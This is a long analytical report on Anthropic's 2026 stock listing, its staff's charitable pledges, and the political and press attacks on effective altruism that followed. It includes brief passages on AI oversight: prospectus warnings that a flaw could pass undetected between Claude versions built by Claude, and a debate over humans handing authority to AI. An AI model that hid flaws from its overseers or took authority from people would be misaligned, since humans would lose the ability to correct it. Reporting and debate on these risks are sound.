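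The caption closely resembles Trump's 2019 promise that America would never be a socialist country. But socialism is a system a country can adopt, and nobody was proposing effective altruism as a form of government. The caption makes more sense if "effective altruist" had come to mean anyone who wants fear of AI to limit how the government uses the technology.

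## How did Anthropic's stock-market listing change the story?

After Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, reporters who had asked what its employees feared began asking what they would do with their money and power. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). It was the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 that day, and many of the company's 5,300 employees became rich, at least on paper.

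The scenes in press stories changed too. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), an Associated Press story, begins with Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei as doctoral students, sharing a car to an event and discussing which charities could do the most good. Jasmine Sun, who spoke to dozens of employees for The New York Times, wrote that their talk about the IPO was most often about where to send the stock in their charitable accounts. In Roose's 2023 feature, the memorable lunchtime conversation was about a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Sun and Roose were both reporting what employees told a visiting journalist, so Sun's account needs the same caution as Roose's.

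The day after the listing, Roose recalled in *Machine Gods*, an NPR segment (Roose and Newton, 2026), that Anthropic had once been fewer than 200 people in a cramped office who obsessed over safety and treated business as an afterthought. Vendrov (2026), who held a junior job there from October 2022 to May 2023, remembers it a little differently in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*. By November he had noticed that the company was pursuing "boring use cases like automating customer support" to get revenue, raise more money and train bigger models. At one lunch, someone said that everyone was there because of existential risk. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool, and there was an awkward pause.

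Mills (2026) reported in an August *Scoop* for Axios that Anthropic itself worried people were joining for the money. According to Fortune (2026), interviewers asked candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero. The question is reasonable, but any candidate who wants the job can guess the right answer.

### What the pledges are worth

All seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. In March 2026, Transformer estimated what this meant for each of them. Forbes had put each founder's stake at about 1.8 percent, and Anthropic's latest funding round had valued the company at $380 billion. In billions of dollars, one founder's pledge was therefore worth

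$$380 \times 0.018 \times 0.8 \approx 5.5,$$

which Transformer gave as roughly $5.4 billion. At the listing price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, so the same stake gives

$$1{,}500 \times 0.018 \times 0.8 = 21.6,$$

or about $151 billion for all seven.

That is probably too high. Pollard put the seven pledges at $112 billion at the listing price, or $16 billion each. This implies that each founder owns about $20 billion of stock, or 1.3 percent of the company. Anthropic has issued a lot of new shares since February, which reduces everyone's percentage, and the Forbes estimate may have been too high to begin with. Even $112 billion is about 14 times the $8 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed to its causes since 2014. If Anthropic were worth only $1 trillion, the pledges would be worth about $75 billion.

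TechCrunch estimated that the listing could send $156 billion to charity, according to *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026). About $80 billion of that would go to a new Public Benefit Fund, to which Anthropic has committed 5 percent of its shares. Employees' pledges account for $23 billion, and the company's promise to match them for $53 billion. The estimate apparently leaves out most of the founders' giving, since their $112 billion is far more than the $23 billion it counts in employee pledges.

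Anthropic's donation matching is unusually generous. Staff members have said publicly that the company adds three dollars for every dollar given by employees who joined before about the middle of 2024, on up to half of their equity. It matches later hires' donations one for one. If an early employee with $10 million in stock gives away half, the company adds $15 million, so charities receive $20 million. TechCrunch's figures imply an average match of about 2.3 to 1, which fits a mixture of early and late employees.

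Shareholders pay for this because Anthropic matches the gifts with its own stock. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (The Information) that the company had disclosed to prospective investors a large non-cash expense for the matching.

### What is binding

Transformer pointed out that the Giving What We Can pledge has no legal force. The founders' larger promise may not be legally binding either. Amodei stated it in one sentence of his January essay and mentioned no contract or deadline.

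An employee who has moved shares into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account run by a sponsoring nonprofit, is much more committed. The gift is final, and the donor can take the tax deduction at once but can only recommend which charities should get the money. US law also sets no deadline for paying it out. Most of the employees' shares have not reached that stage, since many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their stock until the spring of 2027.

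Employees accepted jobs partly because of the company's promises, so those promises look firmer than the founders'. One early employee considered the match part of the compensation package and would have been very surprised if Anthropic had changed it.

So the largest sum depends mostly on the founders keeping their word. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe." But Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has harshly criticized effective altruism, told Transformer that he trusts Anthropic's employees to mostly keep their promises. David Callahan of Inside Philanthropy expected the same, asking what else they could do with so much money: "Leave your kid $14b?"

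There is also some evidence that the founders did not make their pledge for the IPO. Vendrov recalls that after he interviewed at Anthropic in 2022, a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity and said all the co-founders had done so. He said yes, and it felt "a bit ambiguous" to him whether the job offer depended on his answer. Vendrov warns that he is writing from memory and giving the gist of conversations, and that one junior employee's experience doesn't show what Anthropic is like. If he remembers correctly, the founders had already pledged most of their stock when nobody knew whether it would be worth anything.

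The story also shows why pledges are imperfect evidence of generosity. Someone who thinks a job may depend on saying yes has a selfish reason to pledge. But Vendrov recalled that after the company brought in a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder complained that they weren't there to "get rich and eat caviar" and said he would have preferred rice and beans. He had no obvious selfish reason to say this to his own staff.

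### Self-serving altruism

The day after the listing, the philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism's big payday*, an article in UnHerd, that utilitarianism often lets people convince themselves that whatever benefits them is also for the general good. Her example is "earning to give," which means taking a well-paid job to donate more. Critics say people have used it to justify mansions and luxury vegan restaurants, on the theory that these attract other rich people to the cause.

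But a pledge guards against this temptation, because a person who has irrevocably given away the stock can't later decide that spending it on themselves would do more good. People of every moral outlook make excuses for spending money on themselves, and many effective altruists aren't utilitarians. Her point about comfort still holds, though, because a founder who gives away 80 percent of $20 billion still has $4 billion.

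Her argument is more worrying when applied to Anthropic's work than to what its employees buy. Giving the money away removes the selfish motive for rushing a model but leaves a charitable one. An employee who has promised half of her stock to malaria charities has a new and respectable reason to want the price to rise. If delaying a model would cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, it would also cut her donation by a tenth, and she could estimate how many children would go without bed nets.

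### A movement with too much money

Two other critics object to where the money will go. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, published in the newsletter Hard Reset, Shultz (2026) writes that the listing enriched people who are effective altruists, "hiding in plain sight," or at least curious about the movement. He thinks effective altruists believe they are smarter than everyone else and so know best where their money should go. He doesn't see how this differs from other wealthy people's pet causes.

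Shultz relies mainly on the guest post that Amodei wrote for GiveWell in 2010. Amodei was deciding whether to give $10,000 to a group that fought tuberculosis in adults or to one that vaccinated African children. He leaned toward the tuberculosis group because he thought an adult's death was "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death," though he later changed his mind, according to a New York Times investigation that Shultz cites. Shultz finds it "unbecoming" to put numbers on human life this way.

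Many people will share that reaction, but Amodei could not avoid the comparison because he had one sum of money and two groups of strangers who might die. If he had chosen by instinct, he would still have favored one group, but readers could not have disputed his reasons as they could once he wrote the number down.

Shultz's argument about power is stronger. A few hundred unelected people may soon decide how to spend more money than most governments give in foreign aid. But if they are like other rich donors, as he says, this is an objection to great fortunes in general and only a weak one to effective altruism.

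In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026), one of the movement's fiercest critics, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicts that the listing will bring the movement billions of dollars. Torres thinks effective altruism is especially harmful and mainly cites how its leaders behaved the last time they had money. Bankman-Fried lived in a $35 million penthouse while prominent effective altruists praised his modest habits, and one of the movement's main organizations bought an estate in Oxfordshire for $18.5 million.

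These are good reasons to want independent auditors and skeptical trustees, but weaker reasons to hope the money never arrives. Much of it may go to groups like GiveWell's top charities, which pay for malaria medicine, bed nets and childhood vaccines. Not all of it will go to the movement, either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that at least one Anthropic co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, the administration's savings program for children.

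FTX's wealth, unlike Anthropic's, came from fraud, and charities had to return some of Bankman-Fried's grants as a result. Jeff Kaufman, who works at a biosecurity nonprofit, told Transformer that nobody could claw back donations of legitimately earned stock, even if the AI industry collapsed. But a charity that had hired people in expectation of later gifts would still be in trouble. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to depend too heavily on one funder.

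### Too invested to restrain the industry

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published in AI Frontiers on the day of the listing, Connor Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists are now too entangled with AI companies to stop them, and too willing to let AI take over the future. This worries him more than how they will spend their money. He wants humanists to lead instead.

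The biggest donors show how hard it is to cut the financial tie. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times. That was decent of them, but if the nonprofit still holds the shares, it will have more to give away when Anthropic does well. Their charitable plans would then still depend on a company they might need to criticize.

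One Anthropic employee argued publicly that owning stock did not much affect their decisions. They had also considered irrevocably giving all of it away, mainly so that at least one employee would be visibly free of this bias. The reason for giving the stock away is more convincing than the claim that it had little effect, since people are poor judges of how money affects them.

The best counterexample to Williams is Jacob Coxon, who gave up his equity to leave Anthropic, as Mills (2026) reported in a September *Scoop*. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told her. Anthropic's staff have also funded efforts to restrain their own industry. By March 2026 they had given $401,250 to campaigns supporting four politicians favored by people concerned about AI safety, including Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in California. But Coxon's example also supports Williams's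 argument, because most people won't speak freely if they have to give up their equity to do it.

The national security establishment probably doesn't run Anthropic, since the Pentagon blacklisted the company. Some people could still see its influence, rather than effective altruism's, in Anthropic's governance, especially now that the head of a security think tank sits on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, though one trustee can't outvote the others. Vendrov's memoir gives this view some support. A co-founder told him in 2022 that "the serious people" in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted him, and an FBI agent later spoke to the whole staff about foreign spies. But any AI company has good reason to worry about spies.

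### A prospectus full of doom

Wired described the listing as "also a doomsday primer," and others read Anthropic's prospectus the same way. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) called the prospectus's warnings some of the most extreme in the history of such filings. The writer P.M. Carpenter counted 135 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in its 409 pages, nearly 100 of which cover risk factors. *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) compared the document to the Book of Revelation.

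The law explains much of this. Companies that sell shares to the public have to tell buyers what could go wrong, as Direct Message News noted, and disclosing a danger also makes a company harder to sue over it. Lawyers therefore have good reason to list every disaster they can think of, so a long list of risks is poor evidence that the executives are very worried about them.

Some of the warnings, however, are too specific to be routine language from a software company's filing. Anthropic uses Claude to build new versions of Claude, and it warns in the prospectus that a flaw in one version could spread to the next and become hard to detect. It also warns that it may not notice a significant acceleration in its own development "until after it has occurred." Carpenter was amused that the document then treats such problems as threats to Anthropic's ability to release products, but a prospectus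 is written to inform investors about financial risks.

Direct Message News argued that investors had accepted the risk of catastrophe in exchange for a share of the profits, while everyone else would bear the same risk without having been asked. This is a serious objection to building the technology at all, and it applies equally to AI companies that have never published a prospectus.

British commentary after the listing was even gloomier. The Week's *Anthropic* (2026) asked whether buyers were "investing in the apocalypse." In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d'Ancona (2026) accused the company of making pious claims about preventing a disaster that it was bringing closer. His headline also called its people "the 'good guys' who could kill us all," portraying Anthropic as a conscience, a sect and a danger at once. Nolan reported that Daniela Amodei had joked at the Nasdaq that week about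 how some people might call Anthropic weird.

### Should people hand decisions to AI?

Six days after the listing, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI systems, and in many cases should, once it is safe (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). This belief sounds almost like the opposite of doomerism. Mills's sources were people familiar with internal discussions, and she did not say how many employees held this view.

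The reasoning starts with self-driving cars. If statistics show that they kill fewer people than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive less. The same argument applies to an AI that diagnoses diseases or prevents disasters better than anyone else, and eventually refusing to let it decide begins to look irrational or even unethical. Critics reply that the steps may each be sensible and still leave people with no say over their own future.

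Mills supported the story with Dario Amodei's words. In a February 2026 interview with The New York Times, he said people would want to "turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to humans. In an essay that year, he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Mills also cited an old Anthropic slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box." But she reported that Amodei had also said people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions, and a spokesperson said Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

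Amodei replied on X the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will" to AI (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He said the report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He argued that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, just as people should reject an autocrat even if he made decisions more efficiently. Axios stood by its reporting.

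Amodei's distinction answers most of the quotations, because an AI that drives a car or runs a laboratory isn't governing. It works less well for the essay, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he had offered that economy only as one possibility, and suggested that the AI's judgments could derive from human values. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story in The Straits Times, reported that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

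His denial also doesn't contradict the main claim in the Axios story, which was about employees, since a chief executive can reject a view that many of his staff hold. Believing that a handover will happen is also very different from believing that it should. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the expectation of a handover was extremely common in AI safety circles, but that people "don't always think it's good." Someone who expects humans to lose control fits the usual picture of a doomer only if they dread it rather than welcome it.

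Rivals had been making this argument for weeks. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman called the idea terrible. Amodei accused unnamed competitors of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He said they repeated slogans about human control without building anything different. His criticism had some merit, since every leading lab sells systems that do more and more work without supervision.

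Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we may want limits" on AI that builds its own successors, but did not say where the limit should be. He also wrote that he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. According to the company's prospectus, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September.

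## Did the press portraits feed the attacks?

Critics have attacked Anthropic with the same two labels that reporters attached to it in 2023. Sometimes they got the labels from those reporters, but an attack can resemble a profile for other reasons. The evidence needed to show a connection depends on how the connection came about.

When a critic draws on a profile, the link is easy to prove, because the critic usually names the article or repeats a detail that appeared nowhere else. If a critic repeats a reporter's mistake, such as a wrong date, the critic almost certainly copied it. The forum user burner2, who accused Anthropic of a lack of candor in 2025, openly started from two quotations in Wired. But a quotation doesn't prove that the profile mattered much, since someone who already disliked the company might have made the same argument without it.

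A profile can also make a little-known person prominent enough that critics look for what she wrote years ago. The damaging material is then her own, and the reporter may never have mentioned it. The main evidence that a profile had this effect is timing. People would have to start sharing the old text soon after the profile appeared, and ideally mention the profile when they did. If they were sharing it just as often the month before, the profile made no difference.

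Reporters and critics may instead go separately to the same sources. The rivals who gossiped to Roose about effective altruism could also gossip to investors and officials, and anyone can read grant records, forum posts and essays by Anthropic's leaders. A critic who cites such material directly probably didn't need a press profile to find it. When a critic cites nothing, the source is often impossible to identify, because a fact like Daniela Amodei's marriage could have come from dozens of places.

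### Amanda Askell and the lions

On February 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal published *The Woman Anthropic Trusts to Teach AI Morals* (Jin and Gamerman, 2026), a profile of Amanda Askell, the philosopher who works on Claude's character. It described her spending her days talking to Claude, studying how it reasons and correcting it with prompts that can run to more than 100 pages. A month earlier, Anthropic had published the roughly 30,000-word constitution she created to teach Claude how to behave.

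Askell compared her work to raising a child. She thought a model trained to criticize itself might become less willing to tell people hard truths, just as a child who felt like a mere tool might grow up terrified of making mistakes. She thinks Claude might have real feelings, and she expects AI models to "inevitably form senses of self."

The portrait is friendly, and she doesn't come across as a doomer. She trusts society's "checks and balances" to keep AI under control, though she fears changes too sudden for them to handle. Jin and Gamerman also reported that, on top of her giving pledge, she had promised half of her Anthropic equity to charity. She wants it to go to organizations that fight global poverty, a subject that upsets her so much that she tries not to talk about it.

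Some of the reaction had little to do with effective altruism. The Blaze's *Trump fired Anthropic for being 'leftwing nut jobs'* (2026) credits the Journal for the comparison with parenting, then turns to Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company and wrote in February that people without children "lack a stake in the future." Askell replied that she intended to have children but already cared about people thriving, whether or not they were related to her. Neither message, as quoted, mentions the profile, so it is unclear whether Musk was reacting to it.

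Andrew Chapados of The Blaze quoted the profile, then went through Askell's old posts. He found her praising San Francisco's vaccination rate in 2021, supporting government help with the debts of "historically disadvantaged groups," and arguing in 2024 that legal and illegal immigration are separate issues. He attacked her as a liberal whose opinions were spreading through Claude, and never used the words "doomer" or "effective altruist."

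Critics also found an odder essay, which Askell and her husband at the time, William MacAskill, wrote for the news site Quartz in September 2015. It was about Cecil, a famous lion that an American dentist had killed that summer. According to the headline, "the most ethical choice is to kill wild predators (especially Cecil the lion)." The Verge's response, *Killing off wild predators is a stupid idea*, reported that several readers took the essay for satire and that Quartz's editor, Kevin Delaney, said it was not.

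Later in February 2026, the technology columnist Andrew Orlowski used the essay in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots*, an article in the online magazine Spiked. The article begins with the Journal profile and quotes Askell's line about senses of self. Orlowski thought that nothing she said in the interview had gone viral and that the damage came from the "fallout," during which her 2015 piece "resurfaced." That would be expected if the profile had sent people looking through her past, but Orlowski didn't say who found the essay, who spread it or how many people saw it, and only the timing connects its return to the profile.

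Orlowski wrote that Askell had "called for the culling of apex predators." That fits the headline, but it is a poor summary of the essay, which argued from beliefs that animal activists already hold. Activists want to protect animals from unnecessary suffering and death. About 20 billion chickens were born into captivity in 2013, but more than 160 billion birds and mammals live in the wild, where predators kill many of them. If a lion's life is worth no more than the lives of the animals it eats, "it may be the case" that activists should support killing lions like Cecil.

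The essay also discussed gentler options. A blogger who ridiculed it that week, in *I am horrified at what goes on in philosophy departments, personally* (2015), quoted a passage about moving predators out of the wild and giving them good lives that don't involve hunting. Orlowski left out this alternative, the word "may" and the argument's starting point. He also left out MacAskill's co-authorship, which is strange because he describes MacAskill elsewhere in the article as instrumental in creating effective altruism, so the shared byline would have helped his case.

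However, people who find the essay shocking haven't misunderstood it, because two philosophers did seriously argue in it that killing lions might be right. Some effective altruists worried at the time that publishing it would do the movement more harm than good. They seem to have been correct, though the harm took a decade to appear.

Orlowski added that critics say effective altruist logic makes humans the apex predator. But an argument about lions doesn't become an argument for culling people, because people can stop eating meat. Askell told the Journal's reporters that she should probably be vegan.

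Orlowski then moved from Askell's views to the company's. He found it "tempting to think of the company as an EA vehicle" that happens to make AI models, and he accused effective altruism of ignoring the needs of people alive today. The profile he started from contradicts this, at least for Askell, who chose the poverty of people alive today as the cause for half her equity. An essay from 2015 also can't show what a company founded six years later wants its chatbot to do. Orlowski had better evidence when he quoted the constitution itself, which discusses Claude's "psychological security" and "ethical maturity." Those are unusual terms for a software company to use about its product, and a reader can object to them without relying on the essay.

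Part of his case did not come from the profile. He took Nirit Weiss-Blatt's $1.5 billion total for effective altruist funding of work on AI risk, treated all of it as already spent, and compared it with the $25 billion the world spends on cancer research each year. By his own figures, the donors' total over about a decade would pay for about three weeks of that research.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

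Coxon announced in early September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic, and his post reached far more people than any profile of the company could have. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives" in a race toward superintelligence. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared the post's reach with that of two earlier resignations.

| Who resigned | From | When | Views on X |
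|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 100 million within days |

These are counts of views, so someone who scrolled past the post three times may be counted three times. Even so, the gap is very large. Sharma's warning is the most useful comparison because it came from the same company only seven months earlier.

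Lichtenberg thought the audience had changed more than the argument. When Leike left OpenAI, hardly anyone was tracking public opposition to data centers. By September 2026, 64 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity rates. Coxon also had support inside Anthropic. Besides Evan Hubinger, the safety researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton backed his account, which Benton called "broadly accurate." Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell."

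Lichtenberg also offered a less flattering explanation, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible the more they hear it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to think he was more right than Leike or Sharma.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, dismissed the post on September 10, when it had more than 150 million views. According to *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in Claims Journal, he said it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" and described the reaction as "fear of data centers, fear of change" and other fears coming together in "one well-written tweet." His explanation is close to Lichtenberg's and may well account for why the post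 spread, but it doesn't show that the warning is wrong. On the warning itself, Michael said that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with the government could reduce the harms.

Michael was not a neutral judge, because he had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and the two sides were still in court. He told reporters the same day that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from the company. Constantin (2026) noted in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that Michael also repeated the "all lawful purposes" demand behind the dispute.

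The reported remarks were about doom, but other critics soon brought in effective altruism. On September 14, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defense contractor Palantir, published *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* in The Free Press. The essay called the movement "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and compared its members to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard (Sankar, 2026). Palantir had used Claude in its military work until the Pentagon moved that work to other models. On September 16, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that Sacks had suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated."

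### Was the resignation a media operation?

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build AGI, tried to document that suspicion in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). At first he more or less accepted Coxon's story. Then his son looked into Coxon's past, and Goertzel followed up the leads.

He reported that in 2021, before Coxon worked on advanced language models, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022, Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, according to the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings. Goertzel warned that the exact figure was "online gossip at this point," because records of individual recipients no longer seemed to be public.

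If this is right, it corrects a common version of the story, in which an ordinary programmer suddenly became horrified by his work. Coxon would not be one of the newcomers Jared Kaplan described to Roose, who became worried because of the models themselves. His warning would be evidence that three years at OpenAI and a short time at Anthropic had not reassured him, which is worth knowing but less striking than if he had changed his mind.

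Goertzel went further and argued that Coxon was following a "playbook." The career service 80,000 Hours, which is close to effective altruism, has for years advised talented young people to join AI companies and change them from within. Goertzel thought Coxon had done this and then timed his announcement with the support of a network skilled at handling the media.

Coxon's scholarship and fellowship are evidence of what he believed and whom he knew in 2022, but they can't establish that the announcement was orchestrated. Proving that would require evidence that other people helped plan it, such as messages about its timing or payments to accounts that promoted it. His colleagues' quick support is compatible with a plan, but also with several worried people reading the same post and agreeing with it. The size of the award doesn't suggest that anyone bought him, either. The award was $20,159,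 about three and a half weeks' pay at the bottom of the salary range that Anthropic advertised for a software engineer in 2023.

The timing also cost Coxon money. By Goertzel's own account, he left two months before his equity vested. A planner who wanted both the publicity and the shares would have waited until November, when Anthropic's stock-market listing would have guaranteed attention. It is simpler to suppose that Coxon was sincere than that the network persuaded him to give up what may have been a fortune to make a better story.

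Goertzel accepted that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" and said the timing "proooobbbbbably" wasn't a coincidence. Coxon was open about his interest in advocacy. He told TIME that he admired the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast "AI 2027," and hoped to do similar work. That interview is the only press account that supplied part of Goertzel's argument. He otherwise used funding records and online searches, and he complained that the press had left out effective altruism.

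In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, written for a student publication at Stanford, Wang (2026) used similar methods to investigate the two nonprofits that helped organize the "Pacing the Frontier" statement that July. Wang found that Page Hedley, a leader of one of them, had been on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and had spoken at one of the movement's conferences in 2016. Another leader, Steven Adler, had given money to a political group financed mostly by an organization that Anthropic funds.

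Hedley has real ties to the movement, but Adler's donation is weak evidence of his loyalties. Adler is the former OpenAI researcher who told Fortune that many of his peers consider Anthropic dangerous. Donors who support the same candidates will look like allies in a search of donation records, even if they disagree about nearly everything else.

### What the officials drew on

The officials' attacks show much less sign of press influence than Orlowski's does. When Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in October 2025, he was answering an essay that Jack Clark had published himself, in which Clark wrote that he was frightened. Sacks's November post cited Weiss-Blatt, who works from grant data.

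Hegseth didn't cite any article in his statement about "defective altruism." He made it 18 days after the Askell profile appeared, when critics were already sharing her old essay, and someone may have shown him one or the other. But he didn't mention philosophers, predators or a chatbot's feelings. Officials and investors had been using the label against AI safety groups for months, so he could have learned it from them.

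The memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026 is harder to trace to the press portraits. According to Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, its author wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named both Amodeis among the people who built the movement's network. The author called their personal and professional ties "The Anthropic knot." Reporters had described all of those ties, but so had effective altruists on their own forum.

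The memo's most quoted charge is that the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families," people who don't exist yet over the living, and possible machine minds over Americans. Orlowski had complained about shrimp, future people and robot rights seven months before the memo, and Sankar had complained about shrimp and future generations the week before it. The overlap is weak evidence of copying, because effective altruists have written at length about shrimp and future people, and three critics looking for the movement's strangest ideas would probably all find those.

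One profile was used to defend Anthropic. To give the company's response to the memo, Curi and Caputo quoted the 2025 Wired article in which Daniela Amodei said she didn't identify with the movement's terminology. The answers in that article had earlier struck burner2 as evasive.

By that time, the attacks were also producing press coverage. On September 15, Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026) explained effective altruism to Axios readers because top administration figures had attacked it that week. Fortune published Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) eight days later. Critics called the administration's campaign a distraction from growing public concern about AI. The New York Post called the movement a "wacky cult," and the conservative Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel," according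 to the Agence France-Presse story *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (eNCA, 2026).

That story also shows how an attack can gain authority as reporters repeat it. Agence France-Presse called the document "a White House memo." Curi and Caputo had earlier reported that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who didn't work for the White House. Readers of the later story would reasonably assume the charge about shrimp came from the government.

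### How many people know the term?

The label works as an insult only on people who know what effective altruism is, so its reach depends on how many Americans have heard of the movement. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay about saving a drowning child helped inspire effective altruism, responded to a post on X in which the Department of War said it was focused on "Americanism, not effective altruism." In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Singer (2026) cited The Economist for polling that found most people familiar with the movement's principles support it.

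Singer didn't say how many people are familiar with effective altruism, and the result means little without that figure. If, hypothetically, 10 percent of Americans were familiar with it and 60 percent of those approved, its supporters would be 6 percent of the country. People who choose to learn about a philosophy of giving are also more likely to be sympathetic to it. Singer contrasted this support with the president's low approval rating, but that rating comes from the public as a whole, nearly all of whom have heard of Donald Trump.

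Indirect signs suggest that many people still didn't know the term in the fall of 2026. Axios readers follow politics closely, yet Scribner called the philosophy obscure and explained it from the beginning. The memo, written for people in the White House, spelled out what the movement supposedly prefers to citizens and families, including shrimp. That would have been unnecessary if everyone already disliked effective altruists.

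The attacks may have changed this. Agence France-Presse wrote that effective altruism was once little known outside the technology world and some academic and political circles, but had drawn wide attention since the AI warnings. Zachary Robinson, a former Anthropic trustee who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the agency that "people are curious to learn about us now." He wanted them to know that, for many years, much more of the movement's money had gone to global health and development than to AI.
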